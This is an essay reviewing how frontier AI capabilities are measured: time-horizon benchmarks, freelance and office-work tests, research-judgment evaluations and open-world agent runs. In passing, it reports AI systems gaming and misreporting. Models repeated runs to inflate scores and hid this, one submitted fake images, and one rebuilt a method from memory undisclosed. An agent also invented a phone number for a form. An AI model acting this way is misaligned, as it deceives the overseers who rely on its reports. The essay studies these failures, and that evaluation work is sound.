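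The full title of METR's update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model released the same month, is an example. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this judgment mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information Anthropic supplied in a questionnaire and an interview. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

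### What happens when long tasks run out

If a model completes most of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon is near or beyond the length of those tasks, and the estimate depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the data. In March METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. The upper end is more than five times the estimate, so the model could have been far more capable than the estimate indicates.

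METR tried several reasonable changes to its analysis.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Excluding tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Counting all attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 9 hours |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | About 8 hours, though 5 to 12 is plausible |

The first of these changes removes about 15% of the tasks, and nearly all of its effect comes from removing a few machine-learning problems that the model solved unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these problems. METR thinks the high scores are probably legitimate and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

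The nine-hour figure seems paradoxical because crediting the model with more successes lowers its 50% horizon. When a model occasionally fails a very easy task, the formula can only fit those failures with a shallower curve, which crosses 50% at a longer task length. Counting those failures as successes makes the curve steeper, so the 50% horizon falls, while the 80% horizon almost doubles to over two hours.

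Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks rated longest are likely to be rated that way partly because someone overestimated their length, which would inflate the time horizons of the best models.

METR's time horizons may also be too low, because METR averages only the successful human attempts and leaves out people who gave up or got the task wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people's times usually differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

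The rate of progress is more certain than the horizon of any one model, because an error that affects all models equally does not change the doubling time. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The reanalysis did not test whether METR used stronger people to time harder tasks, which could bias the result. The choice of tasks matters more. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

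Doublings of the time horizon can represent unequal gains in ability, even if the doubling time is reliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

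### Clean tasks and messy work

The tasks in METR's standard set mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear goals, a computer can score them, and they involve no colleagues or opponents. METR makes them self-contained to compare people and AI fairly, but this removes much of what makes a long project hard to manage.

METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but the time horizons differ widely. It expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a system might manage a week's work in one field but only a few minutes' work in another. AI agents also did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Code can pass its tests, for instance, but still be too badly organised to maintain.

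Company data suggest a much larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR's horizon with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. Naam estimates that the best model on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast.

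The internal figures are important evidence, but the ratios are probably too high. Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was roughly ten times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio held for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be about four hours, or 20 times OpenAI's figure. When Naam compares the same models instead of using the best one available, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Critics also point out that staff may ask a model for things that no one could do with the information provided, whereas a benchmark maker would try to exclude such requests.

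### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on complete freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare an agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

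In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. American export controls interrupted Fable 5's evaluation after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the remaining projects. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they probably understate what the best systems can do now.

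Better elicitation explains some of the increase. In the July tests, a second agent played a demanding client that opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run.

The Center for AI Safety also tried using AI systems as reviewers, but these reviewers gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score it deserved. In a 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its 3D model, and a reviewer could discover this only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry. The reviewer needs much the same skills as the worker, so long projects are expensive to score.

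Results on office work of similar length are far better. Mercor recruits experts to build AI tests and training data, and its *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that would take a professional several hours. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on them, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68.6%. These models are newer than the ones in the July tests, and the tasks and scoring also differ, but such a large gap suggests that the kind of work matters at least as much as its length. Mercor's agents use familiar office software, while the freelance projects involve 72 file types and many specialised programs.

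### Simulated businesses

To test coherence, researchers need a task in which early decisions continue to matter. Backlund and Petersson (2025), of the company Andon Labs, built one called *Vending-Bench*. A model runs a vending machine business for months of simulated time. It has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each step is easy, but the model has to keep track of hundreds of them.

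The best model in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made more money on average than the one person who took the test. But in some runs, every model made mistakes such as forgetting orders or misreading a delivery schedule, and it rarely recovered. In one run, a model decided to close the business and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The breakdowns did not reliably coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so more memory alone might not have prevented them.

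These models are several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence of how often current ones break down. The study is mainly useful for showing that a good average can hide occasional collapse. An owner who runs one business for a year gets only one run, with no others to offset a collapse.

### Strategy games

Strategy games test whether a system can sacrifice something now for a later advantage. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the card game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Players build a deck over many battles, so an early choice can ruin a run much later. The enemies follow programmed rules and do not adapt to the player, so models can win through careful planning without anticipating how a person will react.

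The best evidence of strategic planning against people comes from Meta's Cicero, an older and more specialised system that plays *Diplomacy*, a game in which seven players negotiate alliances and often break them. In 40 anonymous online games in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. It combined a language model with a separate planning program built for *Diplomacy*, so its success does not show that a general-purpose chatbot could do the same.

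General-purpose models have mostly played poker and Werewolf against one another, so their results are weak evidence of how they would do against people. Even a strong record can hide weaknesses, as KataGo's did until an opponent looked for them. If a company used AI to negotiate with the same suppliers every year, the suppliers would have plenty of time to look for the AI's weaknesses.

### Is planning weak, or do the tests end too early?

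The low scores on freelance and workplace tasks could mean that AI systems plan worse over long periods than their time horizons suggest. The goals in METR's tasks are clear and rarely change, so the tasks leave out many of the situations in which plans go wrong. The low scores could also mean that the tests end before a system has had enough time, money or help to show what it can do.

Low scores on the Remote Labor Index are weak evidence that AI plans poorly. If planning were the main obstacle, AI should do worse on longer projects. 新智元 reports that pattern in areas such as programming, but not across the index. An agent that cannot operate architectural software will fail to produce a drawing whether the project takes two hours or two weeks. Combining 23 fields could hide an effect of length within each field, but the scores seem to depend heavily on skill with particular software and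 file types.

There is better evidence that the limits of a test can hide ability. The agents in the July tests had at most 24 hours per project, and the Center for AI Safety found that extra spending improved results when an AI reviewer checked the work. A test can also end before a system has corrected its mistakes. Suppose two systems work on 20-day projects, and each has an 80% chance per day of avoiding a serious error. If the first never repairs an error, it will finish about 1% of its projects (0.8 to the power of 20). If the second later finds and repairs nine errors in ten, it will finish about 67%. Both would score 80% on a one-day test that ended before any repairs.

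Short tests can hide weaknesses. Over several weeks, a system may clutter its notes or drift from its original goal, and neither problem would appear in a one-day test.

The evidence suggests that current systems are less capable at messy work than their time horizons imply, but it does not show that planning is the cause. To find out, researchers could divide a long project into stages and test a system on each stage separately, then on the whole project. If it completed each of five stages 90% of the time, it should finish the whole project about 59% of the time, assuming that errors in different stages are independent. A result of 20% would point to a problem with coordinating work across the stages, while a result well above 59% would suggest that the system benefits from continuity between stages or repairs its earlier mistakes.

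Such an experiment would need many month-long runs and expert reviewers for each one. This is one reason some researchers prefer open-world evaluations, which closely study one or a few long, real tasks.

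## Can tacit judgment be tested?

A long project depends on many small decisions that the brief does not cover, such as which odd result to investigate and when a draft is good enough to send. People who make these decisions well have tacit judgment, meaning they are skilled at deciding what is good, relevant or worth doing but cannot fully write down that skill as rules.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the best-known account of tacit knowledge. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can find a friend's face in a large crowd but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. Polanyi thought that a doctor's diagnosis and a scientist's sense of a promising problem depend on the same kind of knowledge.

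### What an answer key leaves out

Polanyi's point is a problem for benchmarks because someone has to write the answer key, or the rubric that lists what a good answer should contain, and that person can include only the standards that people can put into words. A report might satisfy every item on a rubric and still be useless to its reader. An excellent report might also lose marks for solving the problem in a way the rubric's writer had not foreseen.

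Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of tax work, describes a client who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. An AI agent correctly found that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on gains of up to $250,000. But it did not warn her that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through. The agent would still get full marks under an answer key that covered only the question she asked. A rubric can include the deadline only after someone has done the hard part, which is noticing it.

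A clearly written task can also remove the need for judgment, because its writer has already decided what matters. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work. They found the tasks so well defined and self-contained that high scores would not imply full automation of the jobs.

Tacit judgment can still be tested. Polanyi observed that witnesses who cannot describe a face can often reconstruct it by choosing from pictures of noses and mouths. Similarly, experts can choose the better of two designs without explaining their choice. *DesignTaste* (2026), a benchmark of visual design, cites the psychologist Teresa Amabile's method for assessing creativity, in which people who know the field rate the work independently. It also describes a test by Pan and others in which a model chooses what to do at decision points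 from engineering and research tasks, without knowing what happened next.

Tests based on experts' choices can also fail to measure what they are meant to. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines a pilot in which a near-perfect score would have been almost no evidence of taste. Three experts had compared 250 pairs of works. Their favourite was listed first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a program that always picked the first item would have got that score without looking at either work. A program that used only a clue in the file names would have scored 91.2%. When Wu and colleagues shuffled the order, all five models they tested still scored 100% on the craft categories, because those pairs were too easy.

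### Laboratory skill on paper and at the bench

Biologists have tested both what AI systems know about laboratory work and what people can do with their help. The results are very different.

Götting and colleagues (2025) tried to test practical know-how with the *Virology Capabilities Test*, an exam of 322 questions, with images, about problems that come up during experiments. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

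This result suggests that some of what experts call tacit knowledge is merely unwritten or scattered across many documents, and that models have learned much of it. It does not show that a model can run an experiment or guide someone through one. Whoever wrote the question had already noticed a problem and chosen the relevant image, but a beginner at the bench may not realise there is anything to ask about.

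*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of laboratory tasks, compared with about five in the other group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either.

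In the trial, a high exam score did not give beginners a large, reliable advantage, but the models may still have helped. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to a very large benefit. The trial also took place in mid-2025, and today's models are much stronger. It did not measure how much a model could help an experienced biologist, who would know what to ask and could recognise a bad answer.

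### Would a professional accept the work?

Another way to test judgment is to ask the people who would have to deal with the consequences. Software is a good field in which to try this because automatic tests already exist for comparison.

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives an AI agent a real problem from an open-source project and runs the project's tests on the agent's solution. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, review 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. Because maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, METR also showed them human-written solutions that the projects had adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and the estimate of about half is adjusted for this.

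A change that passes every test can still break something the tests don't cover, so the automatic score overstated how much of the agents' work was ready to use. But the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors normally get comments and revise their changes. The agents also dated from 2024 and 2025. The study is therefore better evidence of the gap between two ways of grading the same work than of what current agents could achieve with a reviewer's help.

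### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of the job to AI, but it failed every task. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares the usual approach of building complex benchmarks to looking for a lost object under a streetlight because the light is good there, even though the object may be elsewhere.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version from October, which tested six leading models on five categories of regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI judged their output by the standard it expects of its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65% each.

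In November, Hong tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders, and graded the work by hand. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, a large difference that could not have been predicted from their nearly equal scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A model can average 82% and still fail every task, because a serious flaw in one part can make the whole unusable. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others. It would meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 95% per requirement, that would rise to 60%. Real requirements differ in difficulty and are not independent, but the arithmetic shows how a fairly small improvement could take a model from almost never producing acceptable work to usually doing so.

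The models' faults were mostly failures of judgment. In October, they did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at picking up a style from examples. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, while a staff designer produced a clean, simple chart. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In November, Hong found that they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let them grade their own work.

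GPT-6 Astra made the most instructive mistake while running a pilot experiment on other AI models. It capped their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The report might have passed a rubric that checked for a finding, some data and a clear explanation, but an experienced researcher would have suspected the experiment's set-up first.

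The results also show that two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor. Epoch AI, which now partly automates basic charting, dropped that task from the October tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. This affects how to read the headline, because if evaluators drop each task that models can do, the remaining tasks will always show models failing.

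Epoch AI is a single organisation with its own taste in charts and research questions, and another employer might accept work that Epoch would send back. The 100% mark is a standard rather than a human baseline, and employees presumably also miss some requirements in a first draft. Still, the graders knew what the work was for, which people who write general benchmarks rarely know.

### Rediscovering a published method

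*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results of Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which covers the whole research process, from having an idea to showing that it works.

In the test, a model must invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. That method, SDPO, improves an AI model by having it learn from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat. They had to think of ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next.

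GPT-5.6 Sol got the best result. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When compared after similar amounts of time, the part of Sol's method that fell within the rules achieved only 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, so that random variation would sometimes make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol did not mention its repeats at all. The models' notes show that they knew the repeats would inflate their scores, so a lack of judgment does not explain the whole problem.

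One innovation is a weak basis for a general conclusion. SDPO is in the test because it worked, and nobody counts the human teams that looked for something similar and found nothing. If a good team had a 10% chance of finding a method this strong with the same resources, two equally good AI researchers would both fail 81% of the time. Owen and Bye do not report a human baseline under the same conditions, so the true chance is unknown. A model that fails this test might also be good at inventing other kinds of methods.

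The failures in follow-up tests are harder to attribute to bad luck. Some newer models still did not match SDPO, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate test, Fable 5 fell short even when given the text of the paper. These failures suggest that the models were limited by their ability to carry out ideas as well as to come up with them, so a low score on InnovationEval does not measure research judgment alone.

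### Separating judgment from programming

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure judgment separately from programming skill. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second model, the same one in every test, writes the code and reports the results. Each of the eight tasks is a problem in AI research, such as choosing training data, and allows 40 hours of computing on one chip.

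Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best attempt at each task became the human baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn express a model's skill as a compute multiplier, which is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given result divided by the computing time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing time and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2.

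| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best human expert | 1 | |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (seven tasks) | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |

Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. This is evidence that AI can be better than experts at a skill researchers usually describe as taste. It doesn't quite show superhuman skill in the strict sense, because the baseline was the best of about three people per task, and they may not have been the best in the world.

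The result seems to conflict with Epoch AI's, but the tests give models different amounts of feedback. In TasteVal, a model can have each attempt scored quickly and accurately. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, so the models had to find their own way to measure progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the human experts had been able to see their scores. Still, we would expect such a drop if models' judgment is strongest where they can check it often.

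Even when scores were clear, the models were worse than people at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. GPT-6 Astra's mistake in Epoch AI's pilot experiment was similar. It accepted a result without considering what else could have produced it.

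An AI reviewer classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found only components that already existed in the research literature. It found the same for the human submissions. The tasks evidently rewarded good combinations of known methods, so the results are weak evidence of whether models or humans would do better when only a new idea will work. TasteVal also supplies the research problem, so it does not test whether a model can choose one worth solving.

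### Can a model learn judgment from examples?

Polanyi argued that people know more than they can put into words, but a machine-learning system doesn't need to be given that knowledge in words. Nobody has written down complete rules for recognising a face, but software trained on large numbers of labelled photographs can do it at least as well as most people. If experts can reliably say which of two pieces of work is better, or if later events show which decision was right, a model can learn from those examples in the same way. On this view, judgment is hard for AI mainly because developers have collected too little of the right data.

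Tacit judgment may be less impressive than its holders believe, in which case a model could exceed it without being very good. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on pairs of research ideas, using published experiments to determine which idea in each pair had worked better. On new pairs from natural language processing, their system picked the better idea 64.4% of the time, while human experts did so 48.9% of the time, about what chance would give.

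Tong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model on a much larger set of examples, 700,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period in which one paper had received many more citations than the other. The model was better than general-purpose models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro at predicting which paper in a new pair would be cited more. Its skill carried over to later years, to fields it had not trained on and to the preferences of peer reviewers. The researchers also used it to train a second model to propose research ideas, and these ideas had higher predicted impact than those of the comparison models.

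The model's predictions carried over to new fields, so it learned more than a list of fashionable topics. But citations measure attention, which depends on fashion and the number of people working in an area as well as on quality. A model trained to propose ideas that will be cited may learn to propose ideas that sound important. The training data also consist of finished papers, so they omit most failed projects and every idea nobody tried. Finding a good problem among thousands of possible ones is a different and harder task than picking the better of two published papers.

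Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction on experiments instead of papers. They gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, along with the results of earlier experiments in the same run, and asked them to predict each score. Always guessing that the score would not change gave an average error of 0.61, where 1 is the typical change from one experiment to the next. Because of random variation, the lowest possible error is about 0.21. Models have closed about half of that gap, and their error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. They have improved much more slowly at this than at choosing experiments, where the compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

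Training may still improve prediction despite the slower progress, and Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training directly for skill in designing experiments. Training on examples should work best for judgments that people make often and whose results arrive soon. An editor's choice of headline is one such judgment, because a newspaper can record thousands of headlines and how many people read each article. Decisions to spend ten years on a new field of research are rare, and their results take years to arrive. The researchers who made such decisions well in the past provide few examples, and in those it is hard to tell skill from luck.

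## How can ability be tested where benchmarks do not reach?

Benchmarks leave two gaps. Some tasks, such as getting a new product through a company's approval process, fall outside the domains they cover. Others fall inside those domains, but AI systems do them so well that human graders can no longer tell how good the work is. Researchers can narrow the first gap by giving an AI agent a real task and closely studying what it does. This method helps much less with the second, because even a careful observer may not recognise work that is better than any person's.

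### Studying a few real tasks closely

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate ability. Training on similar tasks can raise benchmark scores without a matching gain in real work. But a capable agent may also fail a task because a website requires proof that it is human. With hundreds of tasks to run, evaluators cannot step in to help on each one, and the budget per task is small. Benchmarks also usually report average performance, while a government preparing for new abilities needs to know the best a system can do with enough money and help.

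Kapoor and colleagues therefore want researchers to supplement benchmarks with open-world evaluations, which they describe along five dimensions:

- openness: the agent works with live users, services or platforms instead of in a sandbox (an isolated test environment)
- complexity and duration: the task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another
- number of tasks: there is only one task, or a few
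- human intervention: people may help the agent past obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability being tested
- method of evaluation: researchers read the record of the agent's actions in depth and do not rely on a single score

No single dimension determines whether a test counts as an open-world evaluation. Anthropic had Claude agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The agents worked in a sandbox, but Kapoor and colleagues count this as an open-world evaluation because it was one long task that people studied in detail. Anthropic's agents also searched the real code of the Firefox browser for security flaws, but the main aim was to fix the flaws rather than to measure the agents.

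### An agent publishes an iPhone app

In the first test of their CRUX project, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, software that lets a model operate a computer for days. Benchmarks already test programming, so the researchers were more interested in the publishing process, which includes security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's review.

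The agent controlled a virtual Mac and had accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. In about 45 minutes it wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

People stepped in five times. Four times the cause was Apple's rules, the researchers' own approval step or a software crash. The fifth intervention was avoidable, because the agent could not find login details it had already received. It recovered after a hint. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, it reorganised these checks without being told to and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

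The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, although it had asked for help with the login details. The researchers were counting avoidable requests for help, and Kapoor and colleagues suspect that having this information encouraged the agent to invent the number. Apple approved the app anyway, along with a sound switch that did nothing and a badly formatted screenshot. A test that recorded only whether the app reached the store would have missed these problems.

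### How much one run can show

A single success shows that a system can do a task, but not how often it would succeed. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate from 2.5% to 100%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues do not recommend using open-world evaluations to rank models, since results may vary more between runs of the same model than between models.

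No one can repeat the test exactly either, because Apple may change its rules and a later agent may find a published account of the first attempt online. Researchers can release their logs so that others can check their interpretation of the run, but a long run can produce hundreds of millions of tokens (fragments of words), and reviewers may miss something important. *Transect* (2026) is an attempt to keep such long runs open to inspection.

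Human help also makes it harder to tell how much of a result to credit to the AI. Kapoor and colleagues treated the software crash as an infrastructure fault, which they acknowledge was a judgment call. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) proposes a more rigorous approach: randomizing when a person steps in, so that researchers can estimate the effect of the help. But this requires many runs, and open-world evaluations seldom have more than a few.

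### Shadowing a research project

The same project later produced a much less favorable result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation. The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

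Anonymous peer review would have been a weaker test. In two experiments, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

Each agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model fees and extra computing power for experiments. Both handled the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help. But the authors gave one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other's 1, both clear rejections. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents dropped these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

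Both agents could ask AI reviewers for feedback, and their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of trying a new approach, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software, failed in similar ways on one of the questions, although it used up its budget in just over two days.

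These results come from two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach. The core researchers disclose that they include well-known sceptics of runaway AI progress, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says they would like people who disagree with them to join future tests. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Still, the faults were so plain that a different grader would probably have rejected the papers too.

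The tests cover models from mid-2026 and earlier, and more recent models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

Of 11 specialist collaborators who made a prediction beforehand, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they could not resolve. Agents from the same family came close to publishing an app on their own but clearly failed at research, where they had more difficulty choosing experiments than doing the engineering.

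### When the grader is the weaker player

The graders in the shadow evaluations knew more about their questions than the agents did. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* considers what happens when the system knows more than its graders. It uses "superhuman" to mean performance far above that of the best people, the most demanding of the word's usual meanings.

In 1970 the chess program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but was no match for a grandmaster. For decades, grandmasters could have measured the progress of such programs by grading their moves. By the late 1990s this method would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won, and ten years later their grades would have been meaningless.

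Suppose, for example, that grandmasters pick the best move in 80% of positions, and their choices form the answer key. A program that copies grandmasters perfectly scores 100%, while one that always finds the best move scores only 80%. Better programs get higher scores up to the human level, but a program that improves beyond that level can score lower.

Chess avoided the problem because programs can play each other and the rules determine who wins. Competition also shows how large a lead is. Manheim notes that programs did not pull far ahead of the best grandmasters until about a decade after Deep Blue's victory. But a rating earned against ordinary opponents can hide a weakness like KataGo's.

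Mathematical proofs can also be tested beyond the grader's own limits. Manheim expected people to notice superhuman mathematics once AI could prove things that humans could not, and there are now examples. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. A computer can check 17.4 million lines, which no person could do by hand. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, but that is a far smaller job.

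Researchers can also measure driving outcomes by counting accidents. Manheim considers self-driving cars already safer than human drivers, but points out that they keep to the speed limit. Nobody knows whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds, so their record may understate their ability.

In medicine, the evidence arrives slowly. If an AI system finds a cancer that no radiologist can see on the scan, a test scored against radiologists' readings will count it as a false alarm. The tumour may become visible a year later, but the system gets credit only if someone goes back and checks the original result. Treatment recommendations are even harder to test, because a doctor who thinks a recommended drug is wrong will not prescribe it, which leaves no outcome to check. A randomised trial could show whether the recommendation was right, but someone has to take it seriously enough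 to run one.

Advice on government policy is even harder to assess. When a country changes its pension system, the results take decades to appear, and nobody can observe what the alternative would have done. Evaluators can score any short-term forecasts that come with the advice, and sometimes a government can try a policy in a few randomly chosen towns. For most large decisions, evaluators can only ask experts whether the advice sounds right, and a convincing argument might reflect either good judgment or skill at persuasion.

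Manheim's argument is weaker where recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. Most people who fail to solve a riddle see at once that the solution is right when they are told it. Human graders can therefore often assess work somewhat above their own level, particularly if someone points them to the part that matters.

### Letting models criticise each other

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) build a test on this advantage in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. The test, called critique-resilient benchmarking, has no trusted answer key. An answer counts as correct if no other model can convincingly show that something in it is wrong.

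1. A model writes a question and its own answer. All the other models look for faults in both, and a single confirmed fault removes the question.
2. Another model answers the question. If it gives up, the model that wrote the question wins.
3. The question's author either accepts the answer or makes a specific complaint. It may claim that the answer contains an error, or that it leaves out so much that nobody can check it.
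4. The two models can debate the complaint for up to five turns each. Models that are not involved then vote on it.
5. If the vote is not unanimous, a person decides. This judge considers only the disputed point, such as whether a counterexample really contradicts a step in a proof, and does not have to certify the whole answer.

The method in effect turns answering questions into a competition, as in chess. Marro and colleagues convert the wins and losses into ratings with this formula:

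chance that the answer survives = σ(β − α − δ)

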